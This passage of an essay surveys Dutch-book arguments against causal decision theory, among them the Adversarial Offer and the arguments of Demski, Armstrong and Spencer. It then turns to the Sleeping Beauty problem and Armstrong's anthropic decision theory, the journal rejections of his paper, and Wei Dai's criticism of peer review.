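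Their treatment of Newcomb's problem is less thorough. They put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking one box is worth 10α and always taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chooses correctly above and below this threshold. But they gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, and they say it had nothing to learn. They concede that EDT also recommends taking one box, but say it does so without modelling the causal structure correctly, whereas their agent chooses "for the correct reason". Schwarz spent much of his referee report questioning comparisons like this one, but their case against EDT takes only a few sentences.

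## Making a causal decision theorist lose money, an argument found several times

When someone points out that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists answer that the predictor gave two-boxers less to choose from. That answer would not work in a case where a causal decision theorist lost money he could have kept by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer, then at Duke University, published such a case in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in January 2021. Several others, on the alignment forums and in philosophy departments, had similar ideas around the same time.

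The case also matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem, because people who can profit from someone's decision theory have a reason to seek that person out.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. They both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

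If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds the $3, so on average he makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT, he therefore buys nothing. Under CDT, he has to use his probabilities for what is in the boxes without treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, B1 and B2. Then

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

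Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

whatever he thinks the seller predicted. He buys it, and as soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller can make money even if she is much less accurate. Suppose she predicts his choice correctly 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects him not to buy. He still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 from one of the boxes, but on average she pays out only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 for each dollar she receives.

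Many people are this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. In the forum discussion of their paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested an everyday version. Someone offers to play you at rock-paper-scissors, paying you $6 if you win and taking $5 if you lose. You know from experience that you win 30% of the time and lose 40%, so you lose $0.20 per game on average. But whatever they play, one of your three moves wins $6, one loses $5 and one draws, so the average across the three is $0.33. If you treat their move as independent of yours, at least one of your moves always seems worth at least that much, so under CDT you keep playing.

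### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A causal decision theorist can object that −$0.25 is an expectation conditional on the buyer's own choice, and that such expectations are irrelevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a stage that makes the loss certain.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict his answer to this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

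Under CDT, the buyer treats his future choices as facts he has to predict, like any others. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so he pays $0.20 to prevent it. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. This is a *diachronic* Dutch book, meaning one spread over time.

The seller has to make the extra offer before she sells the box, because a buyer who knew she would later offer to undo the sale for a small fee might not buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also have someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. This is their answer to the possible objection that a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book must not know more than the customer.

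Tuesday's choice makes the loss possible. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20.

### Demski's Dutch book

Abram Demski posted a broader argument on LessWrong, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, by 13 January 2019. It starts from Death in Damascus. A causal agent is equally likely to stay or flee, and gives herself an even chance of surviving either way. As part of the same choice, she can make a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. The bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. Once she has acted, she realises that Death will find her. She then takes 0.5 in return for promising to pay 3 if she survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and she has lost 0.5.

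The commenter Diffractor objected that this works for Death in Damascus but not in general, because a bet can change which act is best and therefore what the agent expects. Demski suggested using tiny bets and offering the first one before the decision, and he built his revised argument the same way. He published it on 11 June 2020 and reposted it on 27 October, after learning that a software bug might have kept it off the front page.

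In the revised version, edt(a) is the utility the agent expects, given that she does a. The utility she expects when she supposes, in the causal way, that she does a is cdt(a). U is the utility she really gets. Suppose that edt(a) and cdt(a) differ for some act a, and that she thinks there is some chance she will do a. A bookmaker offers her a contract that applies only if she does a. It pays her

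cdt(a) − U, if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a)

U − cdt(a), if edt(a) is greater than cdt(a)

Before the decision, she uses her ordinary conditional probabilities to value the contract, so it seems to be worth

P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

This is more than zero, so she will pay some small price, 2d, for it.

While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d. If she considers doing a, she now expects U to equal cdt(a), so the contract seems worthless. If she considers another act, the contract won't apply. Selling it for d therefore looks better whatever she does, so she sells and ends up d poorer.

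In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who gives herself a 10% chance of taking one box has a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108 that box B is full. One-boxing therefore has a causal value of $108,000 and an evidential value of $990,000, a difference of $882,000. Beforehand, the contract seems to her to be worth 0.1 × $882,000 = $88,200, so the bookmaker can sell it to her for $2,000 and buy it back for $1,000. If she gave herself only a 1 in 1,000 chance of one-boxing, the contract would seem to be worth about $979. If she were certain she would take both boxes, she would pay nothing for it.

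Demski used "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts with counterfactuals, including timeless decision theory. He concluded that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match her conditional ones, but he did not endorse EDT, because he thought it gets Troll Bridge wrong. The argument was also a problem for the forum's own theories. If a predictor is good but knows no more than the agent does about what she will choose, a timeless agent must either take both boxes or lose money to the bookmaker, which Demski called "unfortunate".

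### Mennen's objection

Alex Mennen questioned the assumption that an agent following a deterministic decision theory assigns non-zero probabilities to several acts. He thought the argument would fail once Demski explained where those probabilities came from.

The agent may occasionally act at random in order to learn. She buys a contract on an act that she would do only at random. She sells it back only when her decision takes effect, and she then does her favourite act, so the contract would have paid nothing anyway. When she does the other act at random, she still has the contract, so the bookmaker can't be sure of a profit.

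The agent might instead be unsure what she will do because she expects to learn something before deciding. The contract then has to specify whether edt(a) and cdt(a) are her expectations now or when she decides. If they are her expectations now, she may have no reason to sell the contract later, and if they are her later ones, she has no reason to buy it.

Demski agreed that the argument does not apply to an agent who knows what she will do. But he thought real agents usually don't know, since even a deterministic program can't always work out its own output in advance. He also distinguished the agent's algorithm from CDT as a standard for judging choices. He said the agent who sometimes acts at random does not lose money, but CDT recommends a set of choices that would. He still has an objection to CDT, but it is weaker than the title of his first post suggests.

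### Other versions of the argument

The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed published an early, related argument in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In his Newcomb Insurance case, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

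A causal agent who is confident that the predictor expected her to take both boxes will take both and then bet that the prediction was right. This gives her $25 whatever the prediction was. If she had taken one box and bet that the prediction was wrong, she would have had $75 either way.

PhilPapers lists an unpublished paper by Ahmed, *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, dated 27 March 2018. In the abstract, Ahmed argues that a series of choices can guarantee a loss for an agent who follows causal decision theory. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they can ignore evidence that an observer would use.

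Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety on the forums, wanted an example simpler than Death in Damascus and more clearly bad for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In his game, a player chooses "zero", "one" or "leave". If she picks the number that the predictor Omega predicted, she loses 1 and the game repeats. If she picks the other number, she gains 3 and the game ends. It always seems to her that one of the numbers has at least an even chance of beating Omega, so she expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 by playing. If Omega predicts perfectly, she loses every round and the game never ends. She cannot learn that Omega predicts her well, even though she can learn that it predicts other people well. Oesterheld commented that the problem was "structurally essentially the same" as his and Conitzer's.

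In a comment on the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had had a similar idea a while ago and was working on a paper called "CDT Agents are Exploitable". In his version, which has no predictor, a bookmaker takes money from several very similar causal agents who can't coordinate. A reader of Demski's *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* proposed a similar game, in which agents win money for disagreeing with the majority. Since they all reason alike, most of them end up in the majority and pay.

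*An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), by the MIT philosopher Jack Spencer, builds on a case he had published with Ian Wells. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all of it in B if he expected her to take A, all of it in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Whatever she believes, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so the expected value of at least one box is $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40. Under CDT she therefore takes a box, and it is almost always empty.

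In Spencer's new version, the agent first chooses between this problem and a room where she receives $35. If she knows that she follows CDT, she takes the $35, even though she could get $40 for certain in the other room. Spencer argues that a rational agent would never do this, because she would expect to choose well and so would not need to protect herself from her own choices.

### Independent discovery and known contact

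| Date | Event | Known contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ahmed publishes Newcomb Insurance | None known |
| March 2018 | PhilPapers lists Ahmed's unpublished paper | None known |
| By 13 January 2019 | Demski posts his first version | He had corresponded with Oesterheld, who was working on similar ideas |
| 11 June 2020 | Demski posts his revised version | He thanks Oesterheld and Kokotajlo, among others |
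| Before the 2021 article | Armstrong posts his game, and Kokotajlo describes his planned paper | Kokotajlo knew about Oesterheld and Conitzer's work; none known for Armstrong |
| 23 January 2021 | Oesterheld and Conitzer publish their article | They cite Ahmed's unpublished paper |
| 2021 | Spencer publishes his article | He cites the manuscripts by Ahmed and by Oesterheld and Conitzer |

When Oesterheld announced the published article on the forum, he wrote that Armstrong, Demski, Spencer and Ahmed had "independently given" similar arguments. This seems right for Armstrong, whose game has almost the same structure and who gave no sign of having seen the draft. It is less accurate for Demski, who credited his correspondence with Oesterheld, although his contract was a new idea. The article mentions neither Armstrong nor Demski.

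Spencer's citations show that he knew about the other manuscripts, but he developed his argument from an earlier case he had devised with Wells. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite that case as closely related to their own, and note that it was not designed to make the agent lose money. Philosophers and forum writers were therefore drawing on some of the same work, and Oesterheld was in touch with both groups.

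### Randomising and ratifiability

One forum reader, who teaches game theory, said he would toss a fair coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller can't predict the coin, he finds the $3 at least half the time and makes $0.50 or more on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT doesn't tell him to toss the coin. Under CDT, a random choice between two boxes is never worth more than the better of the two, so an agent who always breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and loses money. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing would then lose him about $1, so he would pick a box without tossing. Some buyers, such as deterministic programs, can't randomise on their own.

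Some causal decision theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he is sure he will buy B1, then B2 looks better, and if he is sure he will buy B2, then B1 looks better. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. Deciding by an unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable, but not if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin.

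Another reader thought it unfair to let the seller predict whether the buyer would randomise. This reader would let her predict only his final choice, by sampling his choices as often as she liked. Oesterheld didn't think the original set-up was unfair, but admitted that the argument fails under this restriction, because a ratifiable choice then always exists. This limits the argument significantly, since a causal agent who insists on ratifiable choices and can randomise is safe from a seller who can only sample his choices.

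### Schwarz's reply

In his 2021 blog post *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the probabilities the buyer has before he deliberates. Schwarz thinks an act should maximise expected utility at the time of choice, when the buyer can take account of what he is about to do. By that standard, the buyer can't rationally settle on either box or on buying nothing, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, while people who follow EDT make nothing. The buyer then has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

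A reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* had suggested something similar. An agent who notices that she is about to act can treat this as new evidence and think again, perhaps forever. CDT might then neither agree with EDT nor lose money, because it "does not halt".

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, even remaining undecided is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, and if so, the problem disappears. But he could understand someone who thought that rationality gives no guidance here. Such a person might reasonably pay $0.20 on Monday if he expected, for some reason, to buy a box on Tuesday.

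This defends Monday's payment well by treating it as a precaution against a foreseeable mistake. It helps less with Tuesday, because Schwarz relies on intuition rather than CDT to rank buying nothing above buying a box. He also gives up the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attacked.

Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* presents a case meant to work against deliberative versions of CDT too. One of two boxes, A and B, holds $1,000,000. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. Scientists have already scanned her brain to find out which box she will end up taking, and put the money in the other. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect which box she takes or where the money is.

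Suppose that the scan is 99% accurate. Under CDT, she treats her later choice as something to predict, so accepting the $1,000 is worth

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

But at least one of the boxes seems worth $500,000 or more if she takes it now, so she turns down the free money. More deliberation doesn't change this, because even if it leaves her equally torn between A and B, each still seems worth $500,000.

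Schwarz was more puzzled by a case from J. Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has guessed which box the agent will end up with and left it empty, put $100 in the box after it, and put a debt of $100 in the box before it. If the agent plans to keep her box, she expects the next one to contain $100. If she plans to swap, she expects her present box to contain the debt. Either way, under CDT she pays to swap, and if the predictor is perfect, she ends up with an empty box and $60 less.

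Schwarz replies that causal agents face worse conditions than evidential agents here, because the predictor has put the debt in the box they pick first. But causalists give much the same answer to Newcomb's problem, and people unconvinced by that answer are unlikely to accept this one.

### Whether losing money is irrational

Spencer does not think that a guaranteed loss over a series of choices proves that any of them was irrational. He discusses a variant of Newcomb Insurance in which a causal agent can end up with a certain loss of $15 when she could have had a certain gain of $25. He treats the agent at the two stages as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes the choice she judges better whatever the other does, and together they lose money. Schwarz makes a similar point about the original case, because an agent can't directly control what she will do later.

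Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that an agent can have good reasons to change her mind. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent gets such a reason once the prediction is made, and an evidential agent gets one once she sees inside transparent boxes. But the buyer gets no such reason between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer learns nothing new. The only difference is that on Tuesday he has to make the choice he was predicting on Monday. Doubts about sequences of choices also don't apply to the original offer, which involves only one choice.

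A causal decision theorist could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which would save him the $0.20. He would still buy a box in the original offer, where there is no earlier stage. This approach also makes trivial decisions important. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, she should take one box, because that is the plan she would have committed to before the prediction. If she had no decision to make before the prediction, she should take both boxes.

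He could also value his future acts the same way he values his present ones. A 2022 reply to Spencer in the journal *Analysis* showed that this solves the two-room problem, but not every problem of that kind.

Supporters of EDT can lose money too. Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against them in 2015, based on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and says that one can find cases favouring either side for almost any pair of theories. A loss for CDT therefore doesn't establish EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer concluded that CDT needs substantial changes, which might include giving up two-boxing.

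### More cautious causal agents

Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest a less drastic change. The buyer might consider several probabilities for what is in each box instead of one. In some of them B1 is probably empty, and in others B2 is. If he judges each purchase by the worst of these probabilities, he buys nothing, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, defends CDT along related lines, arguing that an alleged counterexample fails if evidence can be unspecific. He focuses on Spencer and Wells's envelope case but thinks his points also apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's.

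Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that people prefer the envelope because they dislike risk. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent can give less weight to the chance of a better outcome. For example, she might square its probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box. A box is then worth

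(0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25

and she prefers the envelope with its $40.

The same rule gives a less stable answer in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer thinks a box has an even chance of being full, he values buying it at −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25, so he refuses. But once he is sure he will refuse, he expects the seller to have filled both boxes. If her errors are equally likely to favour either box, each is full with probability 0.875. He now values buying a box at −$1 + 0.875² × $3, or about $1.30, so he wants to buy one. Solomon acknowledges a similar limit in the envelope case, where an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope will prefer a box. He claims only that a risk-averse causal agent may take the envelope, not that she always should.

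In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the envelope case with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend both taking the envelope and two-boxing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep most of CDT by making its followers more careful.

### The article and the unfinished theorem

Oesterheld and Conitzer had a draft online before their article appeared, and Oesterheld later said that the published version contained extra discussion of what happens if the buyer can randomise. A reader had raised this question in a comment below Armstrong's post, but Oesterheld did not see it until after publication, so it can't have prompted the addition. In the article, Oesterheld and Conitzer thank three colleagues and the anonymous referees but don't say what any of them contributed.

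Their argument also makes weaker assumptions than Demski's. It assumes that the buyer assigns probabilities to the contents of two boxes and picks the option with the highest causal expected utility. Demski has to assume that the agent is unsure what she will do, that his bets don't change her behaviour, and that she doesn't think buying the contract will have other effects. When a reader pointed out that buying the contract might change what she does later, Demski agreed that he had assumed otherwise and said that a more formal write-up should make such assumptions clear.

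In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Abram Demski asked for a general theorem, the setting in which to state it, and the cases where it would fail. His 2020 post answers part of this, but it still lacks an agreed account of where the agent's probabilities for her own acts come from. For acts to which the agent gives zero probability, he could show only that a causal agent would rather do the act and pay to cancel the contract than do it and keep the contract. This preference is odd, but she loses no money because she does neither.

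Philosophers had long tried to reconcile the two theories in the opposite way, by amending EDT to give CDT's answers. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells both proposed ways to do this, and Simon Huttegger has since developed a version in which the agent revises her beliefs as she deliberates. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's version also needs further, questionable assumptions, especially in Death in Damascus, the case Demski started from.

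## Anthropic decision theory and its rejection by seven journals

Conitzer's Dutch book against followers of EDT uses Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what to believe when you don't know what day it is. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she can't tell one awakening from another. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

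"Halfers" answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing since, because she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

The best-known argument that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 comes from Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two days would seem exactly alike to her. Suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she should think a fair coin that hasn't been tossed is equally likely to land heads or tails. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely. David Lewis defended 1/2 and accepted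 that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning it was Monday. Winkler (2017), in the survey *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, put the number of articles on the puzzle at about 100 and judged that the thirders were ahead.

### From Usenet to *Analysis*

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle appeared online before it reached a philosophy journal. On 15 March 1999 the philosopher Jamie Dreier posted it on Usenet, an early network of public discussion groups. In *The Case of Sleeping Beauty*, Dreier (1999) credited it to an MIT graduate student whose name he did not know, and said it had apparently come out of work on the absent-minded driver problem.

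Readers gave both answers the same day, and some of their arguments were as good as those philosophers later published. One halfer listed the credences Lewis later defended. A thirder who signed himself Ted imagined Rip van Winkle asleep beside Beauty. The researchers wake Rip on both days however the coin lands, so he faces four equally likely possibilities. Beauty is in the same position, except that being awake lets her rule out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves three. Winkler describes a very similar argument by the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius.

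David Karr, another reader, wondered what "credence" meant and suggested two bets. In the first, Beauty can buy a ticket at each interview, and each ticket returns $1 if the coin landed heads. Karr wouldn't pay even $0.34 for one. In the second, she pays $0.45 once, before the toss, and may cancel the bet whenever she wakes, but she does best never to cancel. Her credence seems to be 1/3 by the first measure and 1/2 by the second.

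Elga, who was at MIT and was presumably the student, published his five-page article in *Analysis* the following year. He thanked Dreier, an anonymous referee and the audience at a 1999 conference at Brown University. In his notes, he traces the puzzle to an example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper on the driver and to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, but doesn't mention Usenet.

### Choosing without a credence

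Stuart Armstrong, who created the "zero, one or leave" game, thinks Beauty's credence is the wrong thing to ask about. He put *Anthropic decision theory* online in October 2011, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued a later version, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), as a technical report. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own place among observers.

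Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay x dollars for a coupon worth $1 if the coin landed tails. On tails she gets this offer twice, and since she can't tell the days apart, she will answer the same way both times. If the results of both purchases add up, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If the result on tails counts only once, the policy is worth

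½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 0.5 − x

and she should stop at 1/2. At a price of $0.60, buying gains her $0.10 on average by the first method and loses her $0.10 by the second.

Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), how much Beauty should pay depends on what she cares about. If she is raising money for a cause, or adds up the welfare of all her copies, she should pay up to 2/3. If she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average welfare, she should pay up to 1/2. She looks like a thirder in the first case and a halfer in the second, but both calculations give heads and tails equal probability.

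Armstrong derives these answers from a principle of consistency over time. If, on Sunday, Beauty would have bound her later selves to a policy, and they share her aims, they should follow it even without being bound. This is the updateless idea again, and Armstrong calls ADT a "fragment of UDT". A second principle covers cases with no earlier self to choose a policy, such as a machine that creates one person on heads and two on tails. These people should choose as they would if the machine had copied them from a single original.

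Selfish agents require a third principle, because they don't share each other's aims. Suppose the machine creates either Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal chances, and both of them on tails. If Beauty cares only about the particular person she is, a policy of buying is worth nothing to her when Snow White exists alone:

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

She should pay up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever of them exists on heads, the 0 becomes −x and the most she should pay falls to 1/2. The third principle says that agents should make the same decisions in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. Armstrong admits that causal decision theorists could object to this principle because it treats the two women's choices as linked when neither causes the other.

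In the averaging version, Beauty's limit also depends on how many other people she counts. If she averages over N other people as well as her copies, her limit is 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N), which is 0.5 with nobody else, about 0.57 with one other person, and close to 2/3 with a large population.

The general theory is meant for agents who are not exact copies. Armstrong calls any restriction on two agents' joint decisions a "linking", and a linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. Two identical Beauties will choose alike whatever they believe, so the linking "we will choose alike" is self-confirming and "we will choose differently" is not. An ADT agent adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities for the coin. Armstrong leaves out how agents with different interests should divide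 the gains from cooperating, and so does not present this part as an account of how they ought to choose.

He applies the theory to the Doomsday argument, which holds that we are more likely to be among a small total number of human beings than a large one, so humanity will probably die out soon. An agent who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays if some event saves humanity and one that pays if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. If each event has a probability of 1/2 and survival means that ten times as many people will ever live, the unrelated coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her, because a given sum raises the average more when there are fewer people. She therefore bets as if doom were likely, even though she gives it a probability of only 1/2.

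In the comments on Armstrong's LessWrong post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, a reader asked whether he might be a Boltzmann brain, a copy of himself that had formed by chance in space. Armstrong answered that if such a copy exists, the reader is both and controls both, so asking which one he is makes no sense. The reader objected that the theory still needs a probability, as judged from outside, that the copy exists, and that this might reintroduce the difficult probabilities. Armstrong replied that halfers and thirders need the same starting probabilities. He is right, but his theory therefore removes only some of the probabilities people disagree about.

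### How much was new

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, had already separated Beauty's credence from her bets. The relevant chapter came out in 2010 as "Putting a Value on Beauty", and Armstrong cites it. Briggs argued that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, and that both will then accept the same bets. With Armstrong's coupon, the most that Beauty would pay is:

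| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Thirder | $0.67 | $0.80 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Beauty values only the coupon in front of her. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), buying it is also evidence that she buys on the other day if there is one, so she counts the tails result twice. A thirder who uses EDT therefore counts the second awakening once in her credence and again in her payoffs. A thirder who uses CDT and a halfer who uses EDT will both pay at most 2/3, the limit Beauty would choose on Sunday if she wanted the most money. Briggs shows how to make a Dutch book against a thirder who uses EDT and against a halfer who uses CDT.

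Briggs also had the contrast between totals and averages. Let c be Beauty's credence in heads, and measure her error by the square of its distance from the truth. If errors at every awakening add up, her expected error is

½ × (1 − c)² + ½ × 2c²

which is smallest at c = 1/3. If she averages the two errors on tails, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. Briggs used this to decide which credence suits which decision theory. Armstrong instead made the choice between total and average depend on the agent's values, and stopped asking about her credence.

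Conitzer's two papers in *Synthese* in 2015 tested the same connection. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In his version she wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In each white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 whichever way the second coin lands.

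In a white room, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin said "opposite". If she follows EDT, she also takes her acceptance as evidence that she accepts in the black room, so the bet seems to be worth

⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

On Sunday, she would have valued a policy of accepting these bets at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Being in a white room has ruled out the case in which a black room would cost her money. Under Armstrong's consistency principle, a Beauty who adds up her money refuses the bets, because she would have wanted to on Sunday. ADT therefore avoids a loss that Briggs's evidential halfer incurs, though Armstrong's paper doesn't mention Conitzer's case.

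Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that when the payoffs from different awakenings simply add up, a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total and a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. He did not think this settled the puzzle, because Beauty can do badly even with perfectly good credences. In one of his games, which involves no coin, she wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her choices on the other two days match each other, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses on those days. Under CDT she therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

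The coupon calculation was therefore not new in 2011, and the reasoning behind it was Dai's. Armstrong added the treatment of selfish agents, the general rule for linked decisions, and the claim that no question remains once Beauty knows what to do. That claim is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to defend to someone who wants to know what Beauty should believe.

### Submission and rejection

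Armstrong described the paper's rejections in the same LessWrong thread. He sent it in turn to *The Philosophical Quarterly*, *The Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright, and others rejected it after he revised and resubmitted it at their request. A few times it seemed close to acceptance.

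He gave three reasons: referees thought the paper was not important enough, or they were committed to treating the subject as a question about probability, or he was explaining it badly. He said the referees disagreed about what was wrong with the explanation. Nobody has published their reports, so this is only his side.

The second reason fits what the journals were printing. *Synthese* published Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers in 2004, a paper by James Shaw on the same theme in 2013, and both of Conitzer's papers, so it was willing to publish arguments that used bets. But Hitchcock, Shaw and Conitzer used bets to test a credence or a decision theory. Armstrong told readers that their question had no meaning, and he conceded that he had not cited the work on probability and decision theory that might have supported him. Elga, by contrast, had given philosophers a new question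 in terms they already used. The first reason is also plausible, since a referee who knew Briggs's chapter could have thought that Armstrong added too little.

Although the paper was online, neither Conitzer's Dutch book paper on the puzzle nor Winkler's survey, which lists more than 45 works, cites it. Academics have continued to work on similar ideas. *Against Self-Location* (2024) imagines copies of a person who must bet on which copy they are. Copies who want the largest total winnings bet as if each copy were equally likely, while those who want to maximise a sum weighted by each copy's mass bet as if heavier copies were more likely. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) goes back to credences and looks for ones that would lead a causal agent to the policy that was best in advance. On LessWrong, one reader still recommended Armstrong's paper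 as the best short explanation of how to reason about such cases.

### Wei Dai's objections to peer review

Armstrong's account prompted Wei Dai to describe a rejection of his own. As an intern at an industrial research laboratory, Dai found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic tool. He spent a month or two writing it up with a mentor who used to be a professor, but a leading conference rejected the paper with comments too short to show him what to change. He thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea. His mentor was unsurprised and began discussing where to send it next. Dai decided to have nothing more to do with academia, because he could post an idea informally to a mailing list and immediately get useful replies from people who cared about it.

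Armstrong pointed out that he had been doing that too, as many academics do. Dai asked why anyone who didn't need the prestige would bother with journals as well. He accepted that universities need something to count when they hire and promote people, and that outsiders need to know whom to trust. But he saw no reason for experts to rely on anonymous referees when they could judge a paper themselves.

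One reply was that in many fields, published academics are the only people doing serious work, and publishing is how one gets them to listen. Another was that philosophy attracts many cranks and a "huge" number of semi-serious people whose ideas earlier papers have already dealt with. Dai, who had run a mailing list on anthropic reasoning, said that such people were easy to spot and that experienced members could teach the others.

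Dai's answer is more convincing about cranks than about repeated ideas. No experienced member told Slepnev about program equilibrium during the two years he spent rediscovering parts of it. Referees don't always prevent repetition either, since game theorists had also repeated one another's work on that subject.

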